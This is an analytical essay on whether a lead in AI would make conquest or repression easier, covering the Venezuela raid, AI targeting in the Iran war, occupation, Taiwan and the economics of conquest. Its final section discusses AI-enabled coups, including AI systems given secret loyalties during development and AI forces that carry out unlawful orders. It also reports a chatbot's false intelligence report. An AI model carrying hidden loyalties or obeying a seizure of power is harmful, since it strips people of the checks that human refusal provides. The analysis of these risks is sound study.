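American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January 2026. They reached his compound at 1:01 a.m., supported by more than 150 aircraft (Fortune, 2026). They were back over the sea by 3:29 a.m., and no American soldier died (Axios, *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded*, 2026).

The preparation took much longer. A small CIA team had spent months on the ground learning Maduro's habits. The Boston Globe's *Inside the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026) reported that more than 15,000 American military personnel were in the region, the largest build-up there since the Cuban missile crisis, and that a cyber operation had cut power to parts of Caracas. General Dan Caine, the senior American officer, said the failure of one part of the plan "would have endangered the entire mission", according to Breaking Defense's *150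 aircraft, cyber effects and ‘overwhelming force’* (2026).

AI's part in the raid is unclear. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the military had used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir. Reuters could not verify this, but two sources told Axios the same thing. "Used" could mean anything from summarising documents to helping plan the assault.

The raid removed one man, whose vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, and most of the government stayed in place. AI may well make such raids easier by helping to track a leader or coordinate aircraft. But a raid succeeds by leaving before the other side can organise a response, which an occupier can't do because it has to stay.

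The campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February, is better evidence about AI in a large war. American forces hit more than 2,000 targets in the first days, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The official claim, reported in Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026), is that the military used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets within 96 hours. By the 38th day the total was 13,000, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. That included over 2,000 command posts and related sites and 1,500 air-defence targets, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

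These totals work out to about 1,000 targets on the first day, about 330 a day for the next three days, and about 320 a day for the remaining 34. Staff had presumably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. The steady pace afterwards suggests that the supply of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets limited the campaign more than the speed of finding targets did.

Claims about Maven's effect on speed also vary widely. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, told Bloomberg that its opening was nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 attack on Iraq, when the United States had no such system. The two comparisons may measure different things. CSIS also reports an anonymous official's estimate that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and language models made it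 another five times faster. Lacey draws on the same book but gives five times for image recognition and ten for language models, so these figures are best read as rough impressions.

On the first day an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that American maps still showed the building as part of a military base, and that it had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Both explanations could be true, since a faster system leaves people less time to notice an old mistake. A mistake like this could also create enemies for decades among a population whose cooperation an invader later needs.

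The bombing did heavy damage but did not give Washington control over Iran's decisions. In late July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *How a US Ground Operation in Iran Could Unfold* (2026) reported that the strikes had failed to break Tehran's resolve and that President Trump would not rule out sending ground troops. In November, after his party lost both houses of Congress, Trump said the war was "effectively over" militarily (Madhani, *War with Iran ‘effectively over’*, 2026). He still sought a lasting settlement of Iran's nuclear programme.

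The New Arab's *Is the Iran war really 'effectively over', as Trump says?* reports that the United States had restored Gulf oil shipments, but that attacks on ships reached a record in October. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tehran says it will no to remain in ‘neither war nor peace’* reports that Iran's parliamentary speaker claimed the country had kept making missiles throughout the war. That may be a boast, but Iran clearly still had enough weapons to threaten shipping.

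The Iran campaign is good evidence that AI helps a strong air force bomb quickly and for a long time, but weak evidence that AI makes conquest easier. The United States could already defeat weaker states from the air, as it did in Iraq in 1991. In Iran it relied on bombing and economic pressure, and did not try to occupy a country of about 90 million people.

AI can also speed up mistakes. During the same war, an intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to CNN's sources in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An analyst had asked a chatbot about the cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the material, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The analyst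 then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard report. Troops were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials realised the report was wrong.

In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an Intercept commentary based on CNN's reporting, Biddle (2026) writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That claim goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from anonymous sources. Boarding the ship would have caused a serious crisis, but a war would have required several further decisions in Beijing and Washington. American intelligence made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when it claimed that the Chinese ship *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors found nothing, and the dispute stayed diplomatic. The recent incident involved a false report rather than an autonomous weapon, and people stopped the operation. It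 suggests that AI can make a weak guess look like finished intelligence, which is dangerous when commanders also want to act faster.

### Governing the country afterwards

In Iraq, the occupation authorities made the country harder to control within weeks of victory. They dissolved the Iraqi army, leaving several hundred thousand men with military training out of work, and barred senior members of the ruling Baath party from government jobs. Insurgents recruited from both groups, and fighters and weapons came in from neighbouring countries. The political system set up after 2003 has survived, but the country went through a civil war, and Iran gained far more influence in Baghdad than the United States had wanted.

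The failure in Afghanistan was more complete. Taliban leaders regrouped in Pakistan, while many Afghans came to see the American-backed government as corrupt. The government also depended on foreign money and air support. Its security forces numbered about 300,000 on paper but collapsed within weeks in 2021 as the Americans left.

Weisiger argues that obstacles other than a lack of military capacity kept the United States from imposing its preferred governments. AI would not necessarily remove those obstacles. He doubts that even a perfectly worded message could persuade people to act against their core interests, and expects people who suspect foreign AI propaganda to resist harder.

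But some American officers thought that numbers mattered a great deal. Before the invasion of Iraq, the army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told Congress that controlling the country would take several hundred thousand soldiers. The US Army and Marine Corps counterinsurgency manual of 2006 gives a range of 20 to 25 troops per 1,000 residents. Iraq had about 25 million people in 2003, so the lower figure implies

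*25,000,000 × 20/1,000 = 500,000*

The coalition never had many more than 180,000 troops in Iraq after the invasion, or about 7 per 1,000 residents. Iraqi soldiers and police later made up much of the difference.

The ratio is only a rule of thumb. In a 2011 study of 171 counterinsurgency campaigns, Jeffrey Friedman found no reliable threshold above which occupiers start to win. An occupier also needs far fewer soldiers when it has local cooperation. American forces in Japan after 1945 had only about 5 troops per 1,000 residents and met almost no armed resistance, because the emperor had told the population to accept surrender and Japanese officials kept running the country.

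Automated surveillance might reduce the number in another way. Cameras, drones and phone records could show the occupier who had met whom, software could pick out suspects, and a small force could arrest them. Let *s* be the share of an occupation's work that AI can help with and *c* the fraction by which it cuts the staff needed for that work. If *r* is the required ratio and *P* the population, the number of troops is

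*N = r·P·(1 − s·c)*

Suppose 40% of the troops guard, watch or analyse, and AI lets a tenth of them do the same work. Then *s·c* is 0.36, and the number of troops needed in the Iraq example falls from 500,000 to 320,000. To manage with 180,000, the coalition would have had to automate 64% of the work. Surveillance software alone probably could not do this, because soldiers also search houses, escort convoys, protect officials and train police.

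American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs from millions of people. The records helped them identify bomb-makers and people at checkpoints, but did not change the outcome of either war. Modern AI could make such records far more useful by matching them to faces in a crowd or finding links among thousands of phone calls. Occupying forces would still need informants or other evidence to tell insurgents from relatives who were not involved.

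In Xinjiang, a Chinese region of about 25 million people, the government introduced mass digital surveillance while hiring many more police. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 advertised security jobs in the year to summer 2017. Cameras and software flagged suspects, but the authorities still needed people to stop, question and detain them. Xinjiang shows that automated surveillance can greatly tighten control, but it doesn't show that fewer people are needed to maintain it.

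Automated guarding can also fail suddenly. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used cheap drones to disable cameras and remotely operated guns along the Gaza border, then broke through the fence in dozens of places. Israel had relied on these systems partly to keep fewer soldiers there. An occupied population has years to find similar weaknesses. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* predicts that opponents of military AI will attack networks and data centres and corrupt the data. In an occupied city, they might register false identities, swap phones or report loyal officials as insurgents.

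The counter-argument would be much stronger if robots could patrol streets, search buildings and make arrests. Then *s* might approach 1, and the occupier would need mainly machines, spare parts and electricity. Fewer of its soldiers would also die, which might remove one of the main reasons voters turn against an occupation. No army has robots that can do this work reliably today. A state with superintelligence might build them, so the manpower objection applies much more to a state with a lead of a few months than to one that has automated its factories.

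An occupier's aims also matter. The manual's ratio assumes an army trying to protect civilians and build a government that can survive without it. A ruler who only wants obedience, and is willing to deport or kill anyone who resists, can get more from surveillance because the system does not have to be fair or accurate.

The occupier can also take less land. A port and its surroundings with 200,000 inhabitants would need about 4,000 troops at the standard ratio, even without automation. A moderate lead in AI could make a limited seizure like this practical long before it made governing a whole country easy.

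### Taiwan

Taiwan would be hard to invade because China would have to cross about 130 kilometres of water at the narrowest point, land troops under fire and keep supplying them by sea. China is far larger, but Taiwan is mountainous, has a modern army and might get American and Japanese help.

China is seeking military AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests that China's armed forces published in 2023 and 2024 for equipment and software to support command, surveillance and targeting. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* lists drone swarms and autonomous decision systems among them. The requests show what the army wants, but it may be some way from having these systems working. In August 2026 China unveiled software that helps plan mass air strikes, according to Semafor's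 *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026).

These tools would help most before the landing. AI could find Taiwan's radars and mobile missile launchers faster, coordinate the missiles and drones that attack them, and work out which supplies to load on which ships. It could also replan the operation within minutes if the defenders destroyed a port. But it would not make the ships much faster, and a vessel travelling at 15 knots needs nearly five hours to cross the strait. Nor would it change the sea conditions or the limited number of beaches that suit a large landing.

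AI would also help the defenders sink ships. Ukraine had hardly any navy, yet it used missiles and explosive sea drones to drive much of Russia's Black Sea fleet away from its coast. Taiwan and the United States could use similar weapons in a narrower stretch of water, and they would know roughly where the invaders had to go.

Small changes in the loss rate matter because the fleet has to cross repeatedly. If it loses 10% of its transports on each round trip, 35% are left after ten trips. If AI helps China suppress the defences and cuts losses to 5%, 60% are left. If AI-guided drones raise losses to 20%, only 11% are left. A difference of this size could decide whether an invasion succeeds, and which side benefited would depend on which used AI better. Weisiger expects AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to approach, which would make supplies that reach Taiwan before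 the war especially valuable.

An invasion of Taiwan would be hard to keep secret. The United States kept tactical surprise in its Venezuelan raid with a force that was already nearby, but China would have to gather hundreds of ships and many thousands of soldiers, and AI makes satellite images quicker to search. Chinese companies already offer AI tracking of military forces. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that several claim to use it to follow American forces in the Middle East, although one deleted a recording it had presented as intercepted talk between two stealth bombers. If private companies can follow the build-up for one war, American and Taiwanese intelligence would probably see an invasion fleet forming weeks in advance.

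In a 2023 study, Mark Cancian and colleagues ran a war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. In most runs Taiwan, the United States and Japan stopped the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. That margin is narrow enough that a large Chinese lead in AI could change the result. The United States is currently ahead in AI, which may be making an invasion less attractive to Beijing, provided that American forces would fight.

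If China conquered Taiwan, it might find the island easier to control than the United States found Iraq. The standard ratio of 20 troops per 1,000 residents implies about 460,000 troops for Taiwan's 23 million people, but China could also bring police who speak the language and have used mass surveillance at home. They could take over Taiwan's complete household register, as the Germans did with the Dutch population register, and a phone network with excellent coverage. So the sea crossing, where AI helps both sides, may protect Taiwan more than the difficulty of occupying it.

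## Would a state that is already ahead want more territory?

A state that could easily seize a port or an island would still need a reason to. Rulers have taken land for its wealth, to make their borders safer, to recover what they regard as a lost part of the nation, and to look strong at home. A lead in AI could change how much wealth or safety a piece of land provides, but it has little effect on the other two motives.

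### Does conquest pay?

In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) found that ruthless occupiers could profit from conquering industrial societies. He studied five occupations between 1910 and 1989, including Nazi rule in western Europe and the Japanese and Soviet empires. Many scholars had assumed by the 1990s that a nationalist population would strike, sabotage and rebel until the invader's gains were gone. But people in an industrial economy need wages to eat, so an occupier can make them choose between work and hunger. By later estimates, occupied France paid Germany more than a third of its output in most years. Liberman considers it a conservative estimate that a conquered country is worth half as much economically as a committed ally.

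His accounts leave out the cost of winning the war and of any retaliation by other countries. He agrees that conquest typically loses money once those costs are included.

A rough sum shows what the profit depends on. Let *y* be the target's yearly output per resident, *e* the share an occupier can take, *r* the number of occupation troops per resident, and *k* the yearly cost of one soldier. The occupation covers its own costs if

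*e·y > r·k*

Suppose an occupied territory produces $30,000 per resident each year, the occupier takes 20% of that, and occupation requires the usual 20 troops per 1,000 residents. If a soldier costs $200,000 a year, the occupier gains $6,000 per resident and spends $4,000. If a soldier costs $1 million, roughly what the United States spent per soldier in Afghanistan, the occupier spends $20,000 per resident and loses $14,000. A richer target therefore yields more revenue, but a rich occupier finds it harder to profit because its soldiers cost more.

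*Crude Calculations* (Coe and Markowitz, 2021) uses a related argument to explain why powerful countries no longer conquer states with easily extractable wealth, such as oil. High productivity raises the opportunity cost of conquest, because the people and money it takes could earn more at home. But high productivity also makes conquest more profitable. *Productive Pacifists* (Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues, 2020) links territorial ambition to how much a state's income depends on rents from land. On this view, a state that earns its income from software should want land less than one that depends on oil.

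Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, accepts Liberman's finding that conquered people do not automatically resist, but doubts that Liberman's cases are typical, because they include only countries that an invader had already beaten and begun to exploit. France, which gave in quickly in 1940, was fairly easy to occupy. Britain fought on, and would probably have been much harder to run if Germany had conquered it.

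The Soviet empire in eastern Europe is Liberman's only case from after 1945, and Brooks considers it Liberman's weakest. One estimate put the cost of the whole Soviet empire at up to 3% of national output in 1980, with nearly two-thirds of that going to eastern Europe. In 1988 a report shocked the Soviet premier by putting the subsidy to the eastern European allies at $17 billion a year.

Brooks also argues that an advanced economy loses much of its value when someone conquers it. Many of the machines an invader can ship home are of little use without the people trained to run them. Investors stop financing risky new products, because no court or election prevents an occupier from confiscating the proceeds. An occupier also has to tighten the supervision that companies tend to loosen when they want new ideas. Since firms now spread production across many countries, the conqueror of any one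 country captures only part of the process.

Taiwan's chip industry illustrates this last point. Its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, but they need lithography machines from the Netherlands, chemicals from Japan and thousands of experienced engineers. An invader that captured the factories intact would probably struggle to keep them running. Brooks limits his claim to the most economically advanced countries, so it does not cover a poor country with a large copper deposit.

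### If wealth depends less on people

Much of Brooks's argument could stop holding with AGI. The forum post *AGI and war* points out that people now produce most of the value in an economy, and that they are hard to control and easy to trade with. If AGI did their work for the price of running it, wages would fall and natural resources would become relatively expensive. People would then live mainly off their property, which an invader can take far more easily than their skills.

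The post uses the United States and Mexico as its example. Today, an American occupation would wreck a valuable trading partner. In an automated economy, the post argues, the United States could take Mexico's land and minerals, kill the population and put its own AGI systems to work there. That would overturn Liberman's logic as well as Brooks's. The occupiers Liberman describes were brutal, but they generally needed the conquered workforce alive. An occupier with an automated workforce might regard the inhabitants purely as a cost.

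*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also predicts that, without redistribution, most income would go to the owners of capital and land if labour's share shrank far enough. It expects some actors to use exclusive deals and land purchases to secure rare earths, semiconductor materials and sites for power stations before others recognise their importance. Buying is usually much cheaper than fighting as long as the owners undervalue what they have.

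AI could also make occupied territory easier to control. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera had argued that an occupier would need to ban computers and photocopiers to stop dissent, and would ruin a modern economy by doing so. Liberman replied that cameras, microphones and databases help the state more than they help dissidents. Xinjiang supports Liberman's view, since the Chinese authorities tightened control there without giving up modern technology.

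Suppose automated surveillance halves the number of troops in the earlier example, and automated production lets the occupier take 40% of output. Even if each soldier costs $1 million, the occupier now gains $12,000 per resident and spends $10,000. But if output halves because of the war and skilled people leaving, as Brooks would expect, the gain falls to $6,000 and the occupation loses money again. Whether conquest pays therefore depends on how much of the economy still relies on people who can leave or stop cooperating.

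For the next decade or so, the leading states are unlikely to run out of land for AI. A solar farm in a sunny place produces roughly 10 watts per square metre, averaged over the year. Powering 100 gigawatts of data centres, about a hundred times the largest one operating today, would therefore take about 10,000 square kilometres, or 0.1% of the land area of the United States. China also has large deserts. Shortages of power lines, permits or advanced chips limit both countries much more than a shortage of space. Seizing another state's chips would also bring little lasting benefit, because chips lose most of their value within a few years.

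Minerals are a better reason to want territory, since a state can't create copper deposits at home. But China became the dominant supplier of refined rare earths by building processing plants, without seizing territory. A leading state can also outgrow its rivals, as RAND describes in its work on decisive economic advantage. Land would become tempting mainly to a state that had automated so much of its production that it lacked only raw materials and energy.

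Automation might weaken trade as a reason for peace. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which robots and cheap solar power make states self-sufficient, so they have less to lose by fighting. This change would probably be slow and uneven. At present, AI makes states more dependent on foreign suppliers, because no country makes advanced chips entirely by itself.

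### Land for security

The sums above leave out the strategic value of territory, which can matter more than profit. The Soviet Union paid for its eastern European empire for decades partly because it wanted a buffer against invasion. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states compete because they need safety in a world without a central authority, rather than because they wish to dominate. Katzke and Futerman observe that people who want the United States to race for superintelligence justify it defensively, as a way to stop an adversary from getting it first.

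A state may expand for defensive reasons. A government might seize an island because it fears a rival will put missiles there. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that rapid AI progress could create widespread uncertainty about the balance of power and fear of being overtaken, and notes that scholars since Thucydides have seen uneven growth as a cause of war. A state with a large and secure lead should worry less about buffer territory, but one that is six months ahead and afraid of losing its lead might worry more.

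### What states have taken since 1945

Before 1945, powerful states regularly took over weaker ones. Japan took Korea in the early twentieth century, and the Soviet Union took Estonia in 1940. According to *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine*, the violent elimination of states virtually ceased after the Second World War. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another's territory. The best-known explanation of the decline comes from the political scientist Mark Zacher, who argued in 2001 that states follow a "territorial integrity norm", meaning that they reject the use of force to change borders. He still counted about forty attempts to change borders by force.

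Later data suggest that the decline in conquest was much narrower. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) found that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war. This strategy is called a *fait accompli*, because the other side has to choose between accepting the loss and fighting to reverse it. Attackers have also increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison.

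Altman thinks the norm against conquest explains little of the decline in large conquests, because small seizures should have declined too if states objected to taking territory as such. He concludes that states are avoiding actions likely to cause war. If Zacher is right that the norm restrains states, a state leading in AI would have to abandon a principle most governments accept in order to take more territory. If Altman is right, it would take more whenever its lead made a war less likely or less dangerous. Drones that could land on an unguarded reef overnight might reduce the risk enough.

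Profit does not explain most of these seizures. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) found that the material or ethnic value of the land explains little of why disputes escalated after 1945. They argue that people more often seize territory to be seen seizing it, and that many attempts begin with officers trying to advance their careers. According to the Dickey Center's notice of Altman's book *Taking Territory* (*Dan Altman*, 2026), he drew on 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024 and found that miscalculated seizures caused many of the wars since 1945. In 1982, for example, Argentina's military government seized the Falkland Islands, home to about 1,800 people, wrongly expecting that Britain would not fight for them.

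Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was an attempt to capture a whole country, which RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls an outlier. Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014, and in September 2022 it claimed four more Ukrainian regions. It was not the world's technological leader, and after the sanctions of 2014 it had little reason to expect an economic gain. Vladimir Putin had argued in a 2021 essay that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. The invasion shows that a ruler with a strong enough political motive may ignore both the norm against conquest and the economic case against it. Russia's losses might discourage imitators, unless it keeps the territory it took.

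The norm against conquest also leaves much coercion unrestricted, so a leading state could respect every border and still decide who governs other countries. Tanisha Fazal, in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), counts the American occupations of Iraq and Afghanistan as violent deaths of states, although the United States wanted new governments there and left the borders unchanged. She adds that the lack of territorial aims makes such a violation different, but neither better nor worse. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, finds that imperial powers were holding back from conquest as early as the nineteenth century.

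### China and the United States

Both governments describe their AI programmes mainly as means to wealth and security. Neither has published a plan to use AI for conquest, but neither would be likely to publish one. Their territorial claims and past use of force are better evidence of whether they would want more territory.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Declared aim for AI | World leadership by 2030, growth, party rule and a stronger army | Global dominance, including military dominance |
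| Territory its leaders say they want | Taiwan, islands in the South and East China Seas, land on the Indian border | Greenland; Trump has also talked of the Panama Canal and Canada |
| Large wars since 1980 | None | Several, including two against Iraq and one against Iran |
| Territory gained by force since 1980 | Reefs and shoals | None annexed |

China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It covers industry, public security and defence, but sets no territorial aims. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) says that Chinese leaders want AI to raise growth, ease social problems and secure Communist Party rule. The army hopes that "intelligentization", its word for building AI into its forces, will give it an edge over the United States. Chinese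 military writers describe wars in which the side with better algorithms decides faster and directs swarms of unmanned weapons. Their work is mostly about how to win a war, which every army studies, so it is weak evidence about where China would start one.

China may also want to spread AI through its economy rather than gain a decisive advantage. Jacob Stokes finds in his CNAS study that AGI is not the guiding aim of China's AI community in the way it is in Silicon Valley, though he says it may become so. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) quotes his colleague Ruby Scanlon on how hard the government has been pushing to spread AI through the economy.

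Taiwan is the clear exception to China's economic focus. A 2005 law authorises "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or peaceful unification becomes impossible, and in 2022 Beijing again refused to renounce force. China's claim to the island is older than the chip industry and rests on history and nationalism, so evidence that an invasion would lose money may not change many minds in Beijing. A lead in AI would matter because it could make unification look achievable.

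China's conduct elsewhere is mixed. The political scientist Taylor Fravel found that it offered compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes between 1949 and 2005, often when its government faced unrest at home. It has not fought a large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. But between 2013 and 2016 it turned seven reefs in the South China Sea into artificial islands. Xi Jinping said in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise them, but it later installed missiles there. The island-building resembled Altman's typical modern seizure, because nobody lived on the reefs and there was little risk of war.

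The American military is at least as open about wanting superiority. The Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, headed its AI strategy of 9 January "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains that the strategy orders an "AI-first" force organised around seven priority projects. The strategy describes the military as already ahead and directs it to build on that lead, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave a defensive reason when he launched it, saying that no adversary should be able to use AI to threaten Americans (ANI, *Must ensure America's military AI dominance so no adversary can exploit*, 2026). Like the Chinese army's writings, the strategy is about winning wars and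 does not specify what they would be for.

The American government's statements about its own region are more revealing. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) adds a "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine, the 1823 policy that warned European powers to stay out of the Americas. Readers disagree about how far the corollary goes. Chatham House's *The ‘Trump Corollary’ in the US security strategy brings a new focus* (2025) takes it to mean that the United States must control the hemisphere politically, economically, commercially and militarily. The Daily Signal's *White House Updates Monroe Doctrine in National Security Strategy* quotes milder wording about cooperation with neighbours and "continued access to key strategic locations". The United States can have access to a location without owning it, as it does at the base it runs in Greenland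 under a 1951 agreement.

In his inaugural address in January 2025, Trump spoke of a nation that expands its territory, and that month he would not rule out force to obtain the Panama Canal or Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. A year later he threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed him over Greenland, then said he would not use force. After the American raid in Venezuela, he said that the United States would "run" the country for a time and talked openly about its oil, but American troops did not stay to occupy the country.

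So far, the United States has used force far more often than China, usually to change another country's government or policy, but more of China's ambitions involve land. On this record, states in Latin America and the Middle East have more reason to worry about an American lead in AI, while Taiwan and the Philippines have more reason to worry about a Chinese one.

### Which governments start wars?

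Democracies almost never go to war with each other. Political scientists call this the democratic peace, but disagree about its cause. Some credit elections and shared values. Others point out that few democracies existed before 1945, and that many of those founded since were allies against the Soviet Union or had close trade ties. The pattern doesn't extend to wars with non-democracies, which democracies start fairly often. Trump's threats over Greenland cast some doubt on the pattern, because Denmark is a democracy and an American ally.

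In a 2012 study, Jessica Weeks compared dictatorships by whether anyone in the regime could remove the leader, and whether those people were civilians or officers. Dictatorships run by a civilian party whose senior members could punish the leader were no more likely to start conflicts than democracies. Military juntas started more conflicts, because the officers around the leader were readier to use force. So did personalist regimes, where nobody could restrain the leader and the people who reached the top tended to be unusually willing to fight.

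By this measure, China became less risky after Mao Zedong died in 1976 and senior party members shared power, and riskier under Xi. He removed the presidential term limit in 2018, took a third term as party leader in 2022 and has since dismissed many of the country's top generals. The United States is still a democracy, but presidents have ordered many attacks without a vote in Congress, including the raid on Caracas. If AI let either leader plan and fight with fewer officials who could object, that leader's country would move closer to the kind of government Weeks found most dangerous. But her findings are averages over many countries and cannot predict whether a particular leader would try to take a particular island.

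### What restraint reveals

All this evidence comes from states that had something to fear. While a state faces a strong rival, it is hard to tell whether it holds back from attacking because it is content with what it has or because it is waiting until an attack is safe.

Suppose an observer thinks a state is equally likely to be content or ambitious. A content state would avoid seizing territory over some period with 99% probability, and an ambitious one that fears its rivals would do so with 90% probability. After seeing the state hold back, the observer should raise the probability that it is content only from 50% to 52%. If the state had nothing to fear, and an ambitious one would then hold back with only 30% probability, the same restraint would raise the figure to 77%. Years of restraint under deterrence are therefore weak evidence about what a leader in AI would do once its rivals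 could no longer stop it. Rulers and their aims can also change, so present intentions are a weak basis for promises.

The United States after the Soviet collapse in 1991 is the best recent example of a state that lost its main constraint. It annexed nothing, which is evidence against the idea that any dominant state will expand its borders. But it fought more. The political scientist Nuno Monteiro calculated in 2011 that the two decades after the Cold War made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's time at war. In the 1840s, however, when the United States had no equal on its continent, it took about half of Mexico's territory, most of it thinly populated. Fazal notes in *The Return of Conquest?* that the United States had completed its own conquests by the time Woodrow Wilson championed territorial integrity.

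Some of the best evidence available today comes from weak neighbours that great powers leave alone. Mongolia has about 3.5 million people, vast mineral deposits and a tiny army, and it was part of the Qing empire until 1911. At 20 troops per 1,000 residents, China would need only about 70,000 soldiers to occupy it. Beijing instead recognises its independence and buys most of its coal and copper. Russia's presence on the other border may be part of the reason, but trade also gives China nearly everything it could want from Mongolia. If automation made minerals much more valuable and local people economically irrelevant, countries like Mongolia would be among the first places where a great power might come to prefer conquest to trade.

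## Would rulers turn it on their own population first?

Foreign armies remove very few autocrats. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, collected data on the 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than through natural death or a regular procedure such as an election or hereditary succession. He could establish what happened to 303 of them.

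| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls all 205 removals by insiders coups, whether or not soldiers took part, including Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. These figures suggest that a ruler who mainly wants to stay in office should worry more about his own ministers and generals than about the public, and more about the public than about foreign states. The leaders of China and the United States have even less reason than most to fear invasion, because both countries have nuclear weapons.

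The figures don't give the yearly risk of each kind of removal, since they leave out autocrats who died in office or retired. They also reflect precautions rulers had taken. Uprisings may have toppled so few of them partly because secret police broke up most protests early. The figures cover only dictatorships. American presidents leave office through elections and term limits, so a president who wanted to keep power illegitimately would gain most from controlling voters, courts or election officials.

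Insiders are so dangerous to a dictator, Svolik explains, because he rarely has enough resources to rule alone and so shares power with officers, party leaders or business elites. No court can enforce the bargain between them, so his allies' only real protection is their threat to replace him. Because they can't be sure a rebellion would succeed, he can often take a little more power than they agreed to. If he gets away with this several times, they may no longer be able to remove him. Svolik thinks few dictators get this far, though Stalin did.

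AI could help more of them do so. A ruler who could search every senior official's messages for signs of a plot would make plotting much riskier. Svolik argues that formal bodies such as China's Politburo Standing Committee protect a leader's allies by making it obvious when he breaks the rules. But the allies might not notice that he had obtained a better surveillance system.

Officials have good reason to resist such systems. In 2019 the South China Morning Post reported that an experimental Chinese program called Zero Trust had compared government records and flagged thousands of officials for possible corruption, and that some local governments had switched it off.

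### Replacing soldiers, police and officials

A ruler who can identify his opponents still needs people to arrest them. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his security forces to break up a protest in Bucharest. As protests spread, the army refused to keep using force. He was in custody within three days, and a firing squad shot him and his wife after a summary trial.

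Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that autocracies are limited in how repressive they can be because they depend on people to carry out their orders, and most people will refuse to do some things. An AI system might carry out any order.

Suppose an order to fire on a crowd has to pass through *k* commanders, and each independently refuses with probability *r*. The chance that nobody refuses is

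*(1 − r)ᵏ*

If each commander independently has a 10% chance of refusing, an order that needs ten commanders gets through 35% of the time, and one that needs only two gets through 81% of the time. In practice, refusals are correlated, since soldiers watch what other units do and one defection can start many more. Drones that all run the same model would be an extreme case. If one drone obeyed an unlawful order, the others probably would too, and if the developer had trained the model to refuse, they might all refuse. Whoever controlled the training would then have much of the influence that thousands of soldiers now have over whether an order is carried out.

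Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine how a small group could use this influence to seize power. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, which goes well beyond current systems. Forethought's summary of *AI-enabled coups* lists three dangers:

- An institution's leader could make an AI workforce loyal to him personally, where human staff would have divided loyalties.
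- Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties during development, which others would find hard to detect.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Davidson described three ways an AI-enabled coup could happen: military coups, self-built hard power and autocratisation. In a military coup, the plotters would subvert a country's existing forces, which would be easier if a few people controlled the software running them. With self-built hard power, a private group would develop its own AI-controlled forces. In autocratisation, an elected leader would use AI to dismantle checks on his power, for example by replacing civil servants who would refuse or leak illegal orders.

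Davidson and his co-authors think the people most likely to plot a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. So a government that gained a decisive lead would also have created a new group of dangerous insiders, the engineers and executives who train and update its systems. A ruler who replaced his generals with AI would depend on these insiders instead, and might well put them under surveillance before anyone else.

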